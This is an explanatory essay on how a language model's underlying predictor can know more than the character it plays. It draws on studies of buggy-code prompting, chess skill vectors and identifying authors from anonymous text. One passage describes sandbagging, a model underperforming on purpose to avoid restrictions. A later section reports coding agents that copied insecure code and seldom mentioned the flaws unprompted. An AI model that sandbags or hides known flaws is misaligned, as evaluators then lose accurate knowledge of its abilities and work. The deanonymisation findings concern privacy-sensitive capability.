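# When a language model knows more than the character it plays

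## How a predictor can know more than the character it plays

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots, writing tools and simulated survey panels all run on such models. In almost all of these uses, the model writes as a particular character, such as a helpful assistant, a voter in Ohio, a nine-year-old doing homework or a diplomat in 1913. Often the character should know much less than the model does. For example, a model trained on many algebra textbooks can write a nine-year-old's homework. The homework may be far too good for a nine-year-old, or it may be convincingly bad, in which case the reader can't tell from it how much algebra the model can do.

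Researchers test a model by asking it questions and counting the right answers, but those answers always come in some character's voice. To judge how well such a score measures the model's knowledge or skill, we have to distinguish the predictor from the character. The *predictor* is the trained network, which gives probabilities for the next piece of text. The *character* is the person or agent whose words the predictor is producing. The *capability gap* is the amount by which the predictor's knowledge or skill exceeds the character's. "Knowledge" is a loose word when applied to a neural network. Here, a predictor knows something if there is some input on which its probabilities reliably reflect it.

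### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the network's task as a conditional probability:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ … wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. To generate a paragraph, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

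The probabilities come from training. The developer's software runs the network over a large body of human writing and, at each position, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, so that this true token would have got a higher probability. The standard penalty at each position is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave the true token.

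Training with this penalty rewards the network for predicting what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right. Suppose that writers of a certain kind answer an algebra question correctly 30% of the time and, for simplicity, that only one wrong answer is possible. On their pages, a network that gives the right answer a probability of 30% receives an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). The average penalty would be 2.11 if it gave the right answer 95%, as it should for a page by a mathematics teacher. Over many such pages, training pushes the network towards the 30% forecast whenever the text looks like the work of these writers.

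Kelsey Piper explains in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that next-token training is only one stage in making a modern model. A network trained only this way is a *base model*. To make a chatbot, the developer then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further towards a narrower aim. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes answers like the well-rated ones more probable.

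### The assistant as a character

A base model doesn't reliably answer questions. It may well follow a question with another question, or with the rest of a story in which somebody asked the first one. Shanahan and colleagues describe two steps that turn it into a conversational partner. A program alternates between the user's text and the model's text. Before the user's first message, the program also inserts a passage that the user never sees. This passage introduces a conversation with an assistant, describes the assistant, and gives some sample dialogue laid out like a play script.

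The network then continues the script with the most plausible next line, which is one that a person fitting the description would say. The assistant's replies are therefore lines for a part, as a pirate's or a schoolgirl's would be. Companies use careful prompting and fine-tuning to make the part friendly, helpful and polite, but users have still talked such systems out of it. Shanahan and colleagues recall the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, which threatened one user with blackmail and professed love to another.

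Their vocabulary comes in part from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. Janus calls the network a simulator and the characters simulacra, and likens them roughly to the laws of physics and the things that move according to those laws. A student's failure on an exam is not evidence of a limit in the laws of physics, because another student under the same laws may pass. Janus adds that a predictor's power sets an upper limit on how skilled its characters can be, but no lower limit. A better predictor can still play an incompetent character, and presumably does so more accurately.

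Unlike an actor, who has usually studied a single part in advance, the network starts with a range of possible characters, which the conversation narrows. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Each answer had narrowed a set of candidates, and the chatbot had not chosen one at the start. On their account, the assistant's identity is open in the same way.

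Because the network produces every character, Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it can do at least as much as all its possible characters put together. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't much help a tester who has called up only a few of those characters and doesn't know how capable the others are.

### The next word as a sum over possible authors

A formula makes the narrowing exact. Let z stand for a possible author of the text, together with everything about that author that bears on the words: age, schooling, opinions, purpose, the year of writing. Then

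P(next word | text so far) = Σ_z P(z | text so far) × P(next word | z, text so far)

The probability of a given next word is a sum over all possible authors. Each term is the probability that the author wrote the text so far, multiplied by the probability that the author would continue with that word.

In a simple case, the predictor has two candidates, an adult who answers algebra questions correctly 95% of the time and a twelve-year-old who does so 30% of the time. With no evidence favoring either, it gives each half the weight, so the right answer gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 62.5%. If the text contains spelling mistakes that the child would make nine times as often as the adult, Bayes' rule shifts the weights to 90% for the child and 10% for the adult, and the probability of the right answer drops to 36.5%. With more evidence of the same sort, it approaches 30%.

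The child never wrote down her age, so the predictor's estimate of it is knowledge about her that she did not state. If the predictor inferred it from her spelling, she may not have known she was revealing it. With enough text and skill, the same kind of inference can identify an individual by name. Meanwhile, the predictor's algebra answers have got worse because it became better at recognising who was writing, so a tester who looked only at the answers would record a decline.

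The formula describes an ideal predictor, which a trained network can only approximate, and it doesn't require the network to store a list of authors. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network explicitly represents its characters.

### Yudkowsky's argument that prediction can be harder than being

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than whatever produced the text it predicts. It rejects the common inference that because developers train these systems to imitate human writing, the systems cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. GPT is the name of OpenAI's family of models, but Yudkowsky uses it for text predictors in general.

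His clearest example is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. Computing the hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. Some web pages list a hash followed by the text it came from. The person who made such a page only had to choose a text, run the function, and print the result first. A predictor works from left to right, so it gets the hash before the text. To give the text a high probability, it would have to work out the text from the hash, which the page's maker could not do either.

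Predicting ordinary writing can also take knowledge that the writer didn't need, though the gap is smaller. Scientists writing the results section of a paper report what happened in their experiment, while a predictor would have to anticipate it. A newsletter essay, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, gives the example of a doctor's case notes. The doctor only has to record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then ran a fever. A predictor can make some progress by learning that "cough" and "fever" tend to occur together, but to keep improving it needs something like a theory of the disease.

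The most important case for weak characters is predicting their mistakes. A predictor has to work out which errors a person will make, even though the person makes them without trying. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows somebody well enough to guess that person's errors and perform them on stage. Guessing them correctly does not mean she is as error-prone as the person she plays.

The training objective rewards skill beyond the human level, because the penalty keeps falling as a predictor improves past that point. Most of the replies to the post question whether a given network has actually acquired that skill. One commenter asked readers to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, for a prize of a million dollars. The task is extremely hard and the reward is high, but nobody becomes cleverer by being given it. What a system learns depends on its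 size, its architecture and the computation available to it, and the difficulty of the task determines none of these.

Another reply described a game of rock paper scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is enormously hard. A program that wins a third of the time after training on this game has learned nothing about how to break it.

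A third commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* asked what a real network does with the hash example. A real network writes a meaningless string of the right sort and follows it with unrelated text. Training favours this behaviour. A commonly used hash has 64 characters, each with 16 possible values, and a network that spreads its probability evenly over the 16 receives the same moderate penalty at every character. If the network instead silently picked a text, computed its hash, and wrote out the hash and then the text, the page would be coherent. But the hashes in the training data come from texts the network did not pick, so it would nearly always put its probability on the wrong characters and receive a huge penalty, and training would eliminate the strategy. The example shows how much prediction can require, but also that a network can fall far short of that and still do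 well by the training objective.

A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the title makes a claim about what these systems are, while the argument supports only a claim about the task developers train them on. The reviewer also noted that Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a weaker claim, that being an actual human is not enough to solve the predictor's task. A defender answered that the post was only about the direction in which training pushes a network that has already reached human level. Read that way, the argument seems sound. It removes one reason for thinking that a predictor must be as limited as its sources, but experiments are still needed to measure the size of the capability gap.

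The commenter who proposed the five-minute proof also complicated the comparison with the actress, pointing out that prediction takes computation and that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run through the process that led to it. For example, a pupil might add fractions by adding the tops and then adding the bottoms. A network that plays this pupil might work out the correct sum and then replace it with the pupil's answer, as the actress would. It might also just add the tops and the bottoms, without ever computing the correct sum. Both networks would give the same answers, and both could add fractions correctly under a different prompt.

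### What a low score can mean

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 algebra questions correctly under the best prompt anyone has found. A researcher asks it to answer the same questions while playing a twelve-year-old who would get 30 right.

If the twelve-year-old scores 95, her answers reflect skill she should lack. This is *leakage*, and the score alone establishes it. A score of 60 also suggests leakage, but less clearly. In the formula above, it would correspond to a weight of about 54% on the child and 46% on somebody who answers as well as the model can. It would also fit a predictor that consistently modeled the child as older than twelve.

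If the twelve-year-old scores 30, the model has skill that the score doesn't show. This is called *concealment*, whatever the cause. The predictor may have inferred accurately how the child would answer and given those answers, which is faithful imitation. Or the model may be obeying an instruction. Fine-tuning teaches a model to do as the user asks, so it can answer badly on request without using any knowledge of the mistakes children make. The third possibility is *sandbagging*, strategic underperformance on an evaluation, which researchers study by prompting or training models to do it. In this case the model scores low for some purpose, such as avoiding the restrictions that a high score would bring, and playing the child disguises the underperformance.

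The number 30 fits each of these equally well. The individual answers help a little. Faithful imitation should reproduce the mistakes children actually make, on the questions they find hard, while crude obedience might scatter wrong answers anywhere. But a competent sandbagger would copy the child's mistakes too.

The example also gives the tester the figure of 95, which a tester seldom has. Without it, another possible explanation is that the predictor is simply unable to give the right answer. Shanahan and colleagues describe an assistant whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which therefore names France, the 2018 winners, as champions. Here the predictor is as ignorant as the character. They suggest that a tester can often tell such cases apart by behaviour. When the tester regenerates an answer many times, a system that is making things up will give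 widely varying replies, whereas one with false information in its weights will keep giving much the same reply. A system playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but its story should change from one listener to another, since it has to suit what each of them already knows.

These checks only partly separate the possible explanations for the twelve-year-old's wrong answers. A child with a fixed misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, and so would a model that was sandbagging and had settled on that misconception. The model may well answer correctly when asked the same question in a context without the child. That would rule out inability, but it wouldn't distinguish between imitation, obedience and sandbagging, which all predict a correct answer there.

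In 2020, after long experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means drawing outputs from the model. A correct proof is evidence that the model can produce one, but a wrong answer may come from a clumsy prompt, too few examples, or the sampling settings, even if the model has the knowledge.

A commenter under the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* described how settings alone can make a model seem to know less than it does. At a "temperature" of zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Suppose that under some prompt a wrong answer has a probability of 50% and the right one 45%. At temperature zero, the model gives the wrong answer every time. If the tester instead sampled several answers at a higher temperature and had some way to rank them, the same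 model might almost always succeed. According to the commenter, this caused some of the GPT-3 failures that critics were sharing.

Success shows that a model knows something only if it is well above chance and the procedure doesn't supply the answer. On a question with four options, twenty random guesses will include the right one more than 99% of the time, so a single success among many attempts proves nothing. And if a person who knows the answer picks out the best attempt, part of the knowledge is the person's. The twelve-year-old's 95 out of 100 would easily meet this standard, but her 30 doesn't set an upper limit on what the model knows.

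### Whether predictor and character come apart cleanly

Critics of the simulator frame object that there is no clean line between the simulator and the character. A single set of weights produces both, with no region of the network reserved for the twelve-year-old and no separate simulator that holds the rest of the knowledge. The behaviour of real networks on hashes gives the objection some support, since it shows that training favours good probabilities over the coherent simulation of an author.

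Fine-tuning further blurs the line between the predictor and the character. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, but they concede that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the assistant no longer depends on a preamble. The model's probabilities are no longer a forecast of any existing body of text, and they shift towards replies that raters liked. When a user asks such a model to be a twelve-year-old, it is unclear whether the predictor is playing the child directly or the assistant is playing the child while remaining as obedient as it was trained to be. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that the question of what a model trained only on human text could do had become academic by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data, RLHF and other methods.

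Scott Alexander (2026) makes a related objection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, arguing that people who stress next-token prediction confuse different levels of description. On the level where a language model predicts tokens, a human being predicts sense data, and few would take that as an account of how a person thinks.

These objections weigh against treating the mixture formula as a description of the network's inner workings, but they don't affect the measurements. If the same weights give 95 right answers under one prompt and 30 under another, that difference exists however the network works inside. Both scores come from characters, though, because testers can't test the predictor without one. The 95 perhaps came from an expert tutor or the default assistant. In practice, the capability gap is the difference between how well a given character performs and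 how well the best character found so far performs, so a better prompt could widen it. The claim that the model withheld answers on purpose needs a different kind of evidence, about its training or its internal computation.

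## Code and chess models that match the apparent skill of the author

If a predictor estimates which authors are likely as it reads a text, that estimate should include the author's skill, and its continuation should show about the same level of skill. Code and chess make this easy to check because the output can be scored automatically. A test suite runs the code, and a chess engine plays against the model.

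### Buggy examples in the prompt

In 2021, OpenAI made its Codex models by fine-tuning GPT models on code from GitHub, where programmers publish their work. The models were not trained as assistants, and their successors write far better code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) expected the models to continue confused code with more confused code, even if they could write better code, and tested this using code with bugs.

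The experiment used 158 problems from HumanEval, each with a short description of what a function should do and tests the function must pass. For 30 of the problems, Chen and colleagues wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. Code like this compiles and often runs, but gives wrong answers. Codex then attempted all 158 problems under three conditions: after three other problems with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, and with no examples. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

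Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones. Chen and colleagues show the drop on a graph but don't give its size. The comment asking for correct code helped only a little. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than it did after correct ones, which makes sense if by default it predicted what an ordinary GitHub programmer would write.

The gap between the conditions grew with model size. Larger models may be better at recognising a careless programmer. They also solve more problems after good examples, so their scores have more room to drop. Either could explain the widening gap.

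To support their claim that Codex could have done better, Chen and colleagues define when a model is capable of a task. They count it as capable if some technique, such as a better prompt, direct alteration of the network, or fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, gets it to do the task by drawing on an ability it already has. A model also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the first. They call a model misaligned with the user's intent when it gives an output the user doesn't want, although it is capable of giving the preferred one and of telling when users want one and when they want the other.

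The correct examples showed that Codex could write better code. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether it could tell what the user wanted. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect the comment asking for correct code. That seems likely, but the conclusion that Codex was misaligned depends on it.

They also considered a rival explanation, that buggy code was so unfamiliar to Codex that the model was unable to write good code after such a prompt, even if it could after others. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub contains plenty of code with bugs of this kind.

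Later experiments on buggy code often leave more room for other explanations. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh and colleagues (2023) put the potential bug inside the function that the model had to finish. On problems adapted from HumanEval, the share of correct completions fell from 41.1–54.9%, depending on the model, to 0.5–3.1%. But a model can fail this test without estimating the author's skill. It may miss the small change and write the usual ending, or detect the change but be unable to work around it. Codex faced neither difficulty, because its buggy examples were separate functions that it could have ignored.

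Memorisation is another possible explanation. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code leading up to a line that a programmer had got wrong and later fixed. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of such lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%. The code comes from public projects, so the models may well have seen the buggy versions in training.

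### Coding agents in 2026

Chen and colleagues suggested that developers could remove buggy code from the training data, label code by quality and ask for the high-quality label, or train with human feedback. Companies have since trained their coding models extensively as assistants, but these models still write worse code when the code before it is bad. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor on files containing commented-out defective code, which the computer skips. The assistants produced more defective code, and explicitly telling them to ignore the commented-out lines reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.

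The most careful recent test is in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026). A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching a project's files, editing them and running programs. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places in widely used C and C++ projects where a known security flaw had occurred. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to write it again from a short description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern, such as checking that an index was within bounds.

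All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points and 35.4 on average. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%. Two models that were new at the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also showed the effect. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to 39 to 55 points. A warning about copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to 11 to 32 points.

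Some of the gap may be due to information, since an agent can tell from a nearby bounds check that one is needed. But the general reminder, which mentioned no particular flaw, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the insecure version from 42% to 68%. By Chen and colleagues' definition, the agent was capable of writing secure code in many of the cases where it had written insecure code.

After three agents had written flawed solutions, Sun and colleagues also asked each one whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited a similarly flawed piece of existing code 76.5% of the time. An explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the flaw, but the paired versions had already shown that the existing code did. The agents seldom mentioned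 the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its flawed solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The agents may just have copied a pattern, so none of this shows that they had inferred a careless author. A second experiment separates these explanations fairly well. Sun and colleagues asked agents to write a web application in a project that already contained other, unrelated applications. When the existing applications had security flaws of a kind that could also arise in the new one, the share of correct and secure solutions fell by 3.4 percentage points on average. When the flaws were of kinds that could not arise in the new application, the changes were small and inconsistent, even when the agents were told to follow the existing style. A predictor that had inferred a careless programmer should have introduced other kinds of flaws too, but these agents mostly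 reproduced the kinds already in the project.

The Codex result is harder to explain by copying, because the buggy examples solved different problems from the one Codex had to solve, and a bug in one function often has no equivalent in another. Codex may have been estimating the author's skill, while the 2026 agents were following local patterns. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether assistant training explains the difference.

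### A chess model that estimates the players' strength

In chess, researchers have looked for the estimate of skill inside the network. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess server. The networks learned only to predict the next character in the written record of each game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Karvonen gave them neither the rules nor the players' ratings. The larger network, with 50 million weights, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

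As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers (512 in this network) called activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on the activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Karvonen trained one to tell whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050 on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player. It was right 90.5% of the time. The best probe on an untrained network of the same size, with random weights, was right 69.3% of the time, so some of the accuracy comes from the moves alone and the rest from what the network learned.

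A network could contain this information without using it. To find out, Karvonen took the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The result is a list of 512 numbers, v, which points from weak play towards strong play. While the network was playing, he changed its activations x to

x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If α is too large, the network produces illegal moves and random characters. A negative α pushes it towards weak play.

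The opponent was the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates over 5,000 games in each condition, counting a draw as half a win.

| Network and start | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
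| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

When games began from the normal starting position, adding the vector helped only slightly. The average rating in the training games was 1690, above the network's own level, so Karvonen thinks there was little room for improvement.

The larger network's win rate dropped from 69.6% to 16.7% when games opened with 20 random moves. People who open that way are probably bad at chess, and a good predictor should expect them to go on playing badly, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the network had memorised common patterns and could not play in strange positions. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the same work, Karvonen compares this to an old demonstration with GPT-3. Asked "How do you sporgle a morgle?", GPT-3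 answered with more nonsense, which is a likely continuation of nonsense in ordinary text, but critics concluded that it understood nothing.

Two results support his explanation. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as the work of weak players. This is suggestive, but Karvonen trained the probe on normal games, so it may be unreliable on such odd ones. In a stronger test, adding the skill vector raised the larger network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, which reversed half of the drop caused by the random openings. Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the other half reflects a real weakness in unfamiliar positions or the crudeness of the method. Some of the remaining drop may also be due to the starting positions, since 20 random moves can leave a player in a lost position.

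### Beating the players in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, obtained strong play from a predictor of weak players without changing its activations. They trained similar networks on Lichess games after removing every player above a certain rating. Networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when moves were sampled at a very low temperature.

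Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six bad moves, each with a probability of 10%. A perfect predictor of these players gives the best move a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves according to the network's probabilities, so it also finds the best move 40% of the time. Sampling at a temperature T usually means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. With T = 0.5, the best move gets 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the best move approaches 100%.

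Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players. They agree on the best move more often than on any single mistake, so the best move gets the most votes. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting, where each position is equally likely to come from any of the players, a perfect predictor at temperature 1 can't do better than the best player, because its expected result is the average of theirs.

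At a very low temperature, the model picks the players' most common move, so it repeats a mistake when more of them make it than avoid it. The method therefore works only if the players' errors differ. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on players rated up to 1500, and it did not outperform those players. They think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied. Variety in common positions did fall as the rating limit rose, which fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three datasets, and variety is an indirect measure of whether players make the same errors.

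The gains came mainly from a small number of positions. For the network with the limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and the vote removes many of these blunders.

Zhang and colleagues caution that this is "just denoising of errors" and no evidence that such a model can find ideas beyond a human expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from members of the same group, treats denoising as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources. The other two are skill selection and skill generalization.

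Karvonen's vector changes the kind of player the network predicts, whereas lowering the temperature changes only how the program chooses a move from the prediction. At a low temperature, the program may therefore play moves much too good for any weak player, even if the network predicts weak players perfectly. This makes a low temperature a source of leakage for a researcher who wants a realistic weak player.

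### Changing the activations instead of the prompt

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a network's knowledge when it imitates a weak player. They used Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves and receives the player's rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones, and trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate, and the accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Each concept depends only on the board, which Maia-2 receives in full at every rating, so this stability is partly expected. Still, it counts against the idea that Maia-2 imitates a weak player by failing to represent the threats.

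Jiao and colleagues then amplified the parts of the activations associated with the relevant concept. At ratings below 1200, this increased how often Maia-2 chose the best move in these positions from 14.4% to 42.7%. A random change of the same general kind gave only 16.3%. Retraining just the final layer, which turns activations into moves, brought the figure to 82.8% on new positions. This is weaker evidence about what the model contained before retraining, because the training targets were the best moves and the layer could have learned something new from them.

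A better prompt also shows that a model's weights can produce better work, but the new text may supply the missing knowledge, as a neighbouring function with a bounds check does. It may also replace an input that the model can't handle, a possibility that Chen and colleagues considered unlikely but could not rule out. Karvonen's experiment avoids both problems. The network still received the random opening, and its weights stayed the same apart from the added vector. That vector was identical in every position, so it could not specify which move to play. The network had to compute the better moves from the board using what it had already learned.

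## Naming the author of an anonymous text

The network trained on Lichess games could tell strong players from weak ones by their moves. A network trained on a large part of the public web can draw much finer distinctions between writers. If somebody has published enough, the network can sometimes identify that person as the author of a new text.

### Reports from users of base models

Janus, who wrote *Simulators*, reported that the base model of GPT-4 had named Gwern Branwen, with 92% confidence, as the author of a 300-word comment. Branwen got the same result when he pasted one of his new comments into the base model and added a date and the word "Author:" below it. The model continued with "Gwern Branwen" or "gwern". Since the comment was new, the model could not simply have memorised it with his name.

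People who experiment with base models call this ability *truesight*. The term covers any surprising inference about a writer from their text, including their motives and circumstances as well as their name. In the mixture formula, the model has put nearly all the weight on one author. Normally that estimate only affects how the text continues, but after "Author:" the most probable continuation is the name itself.

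Another experimenter formatted a personal essay as a blog post and had the GPT-4 base model continue the blog. One continuation was a second post that listed ideas the simulated blogger endorsed. Several were unusual beliefs that the experimenter held and did not think the essay had revealed. But the list also contained beliefs the experimenter did not hold, and the continuations missed the experimenter's main interest at the time, AI. Some entries in a long enough list will be right by luck. A guess at the author's name is much easier to score and will seldom be right by luck.

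Fine-tuning had not removed the ability. The public version of ChatGPT identified the same author for Branwen and another user, although Branwen found that it sometimes hesitated to name anyone.

Branwen is an unusually easy case because he has written a lot online, much of it about language models. Experimenters had also noticed that the base model readily produces his name whenever the subject is language models. To interpret the 92%, we would need to know how often the model produces his name for similar comments by other people.

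### How small clues add up to a name

A short text can identify its author because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose that at each token the true author is, on average, about 7% more likely than a typical writer to have used the token that appears. That is 0.1 bit of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds in the author's favour. A passage of 160 tokens, or roughly 125 English words, then multiplies the odds by

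2^(0.1 × 160) = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

This is roughly enough to single out one writer among 65,000. If all of them start out equally likely and the rest write like typical writers, the true author ends up about as probable as the others combined. Another 33 tokens of the same kind would raise the odds to about ten to one.

The figures are invented, and the calculation overstates the evidence by treating every token as independent. Someone who writes "colour" will almost certainly write "favour" too, so the second British spelling adds almost no evidence. If correlations like this remove half of the evidence, 8 bits remain, which is enough to identify one writer among only 256. Some candidates will also be harder to rule out than a typical writer. A close colleague of the author may share the same subjects and turns of phrase, in which case the passage will distinguish both of them from the general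 public but not easily from each other.

Some writers also start out more probable than others. Suppose a predictor begins with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for a famous columnist and 1 in 10 million for somebody with a small blog. After 16 bits of evidence for the true author, the probability would be about 98% if that author is the columnist, but still below 1% if it is the blogger. Unequal starting probabilities therefore make famous writers easier to identify and nearly everyone else harder. They also make the predictor more likely to credit an obscure writer's text to a well-known writer with a similar style. And the predictor must have learned the author's habits, so it can't recognise somebody whose writing and name never appeared in its training data.

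### Kelsey Piper's tests of Claude Opus 4.7

The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, she describes doing this in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model. The first passage was 125 words from a draft about the Ukrainian television series *Servant of the People*. Claude named Piper, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander.

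Piper had no memory feature enabled and was using incognito mode, but she worried that Claude might still have access to her account details. She asked a friend to repeat the test on his computer and also ran it through the API, the interface that programmers use. Claude named her both times.

Piper points out that the opening of a political column already narrows down who could have written it, so she tried other genres. Claude identified her as the author of a school progress report about a pupil's writing on Pokémon and of a film review, although she had never published a film review. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her, perhaps because each word of fiction gave less evidence about a writer known for journalism. Claude also identified her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, in what she considers a much worse style. The essay described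 competitive debating, which she has written about, so its subject may have revealed who wrote it. ChatGPT also named her as the author of the film review and the essay.

Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) adds that its writer Tom Chivers replicated the finding with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have been trained on the book and memorized who wrote it.

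Piper also looked for failures, and found that Claude could not name friends of hers who had published little under their real names. One such friend let her use messages from a private Discord channel, and Claude guessed two other people in the channel, one of them Piper. Given further passages, Claude named other mutual friends, and it mistook a second friend for yet another. Piper thinks this happens because people pick up habits of style from those around them. The wrong guesses fit the calculation above, in which a text can be strong evidence that its author belongs to a small group without showing which member wrote it, and the member with the most public writing starts out much more probable than the others.

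A reader who commented under the article proposed a different explanation. Few people regularly ask language models to guess who wrote a text, and Piper is publicly known to do so. Claude may have learned this and so favour her whenever it is given such a test. The reader thought this would also explain why Claude named her when her friend had written the text. The one full prompt that Piper published lends the explanation some support, because it began by telling Claude that the passage was part of a series of tests of how many words it needed to identify an author.

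The objection probably can't explain everything, since Claude named several other people in the same kind of test. Someone could measure how much it explains by giving Claude the same prompt with essays by strangers on Piper's usual subjects and counting how often it named her. A second reader accidentally showed that the rest of the context also affects Claude's answer. When he first tried to replicate her result, Claude mostly named writers he had listed in his personal settings. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

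### A test on thousands of texts

Piper had chosen the texts herself, and nearly all her successes concerned one prolific author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues ran a similar test on 18,677 texts by several thousand people (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026). They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, how confident the model was, and which clues supported the answer. They removed the authors' names from the texts but left some indirect clues, such as citations of the author's own work. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other writing samples. Desai and colleagues queried them through APIs because, in an early run, Anthropic's Claude Code had attributed a text to the account holder and quoted that person's email address.

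The largest set consisted of 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers never published who wrote which review, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé III, one of the study's authors, had access to the reviews as a program co-chair, and he ran this part alone. Six researchers contributed 398 of their own reviews. The remaining texts were public but appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

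The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author. For papers, any one of the co-authors counted.

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Contributed reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
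| Papers on language processing (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories and novel excerpts (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
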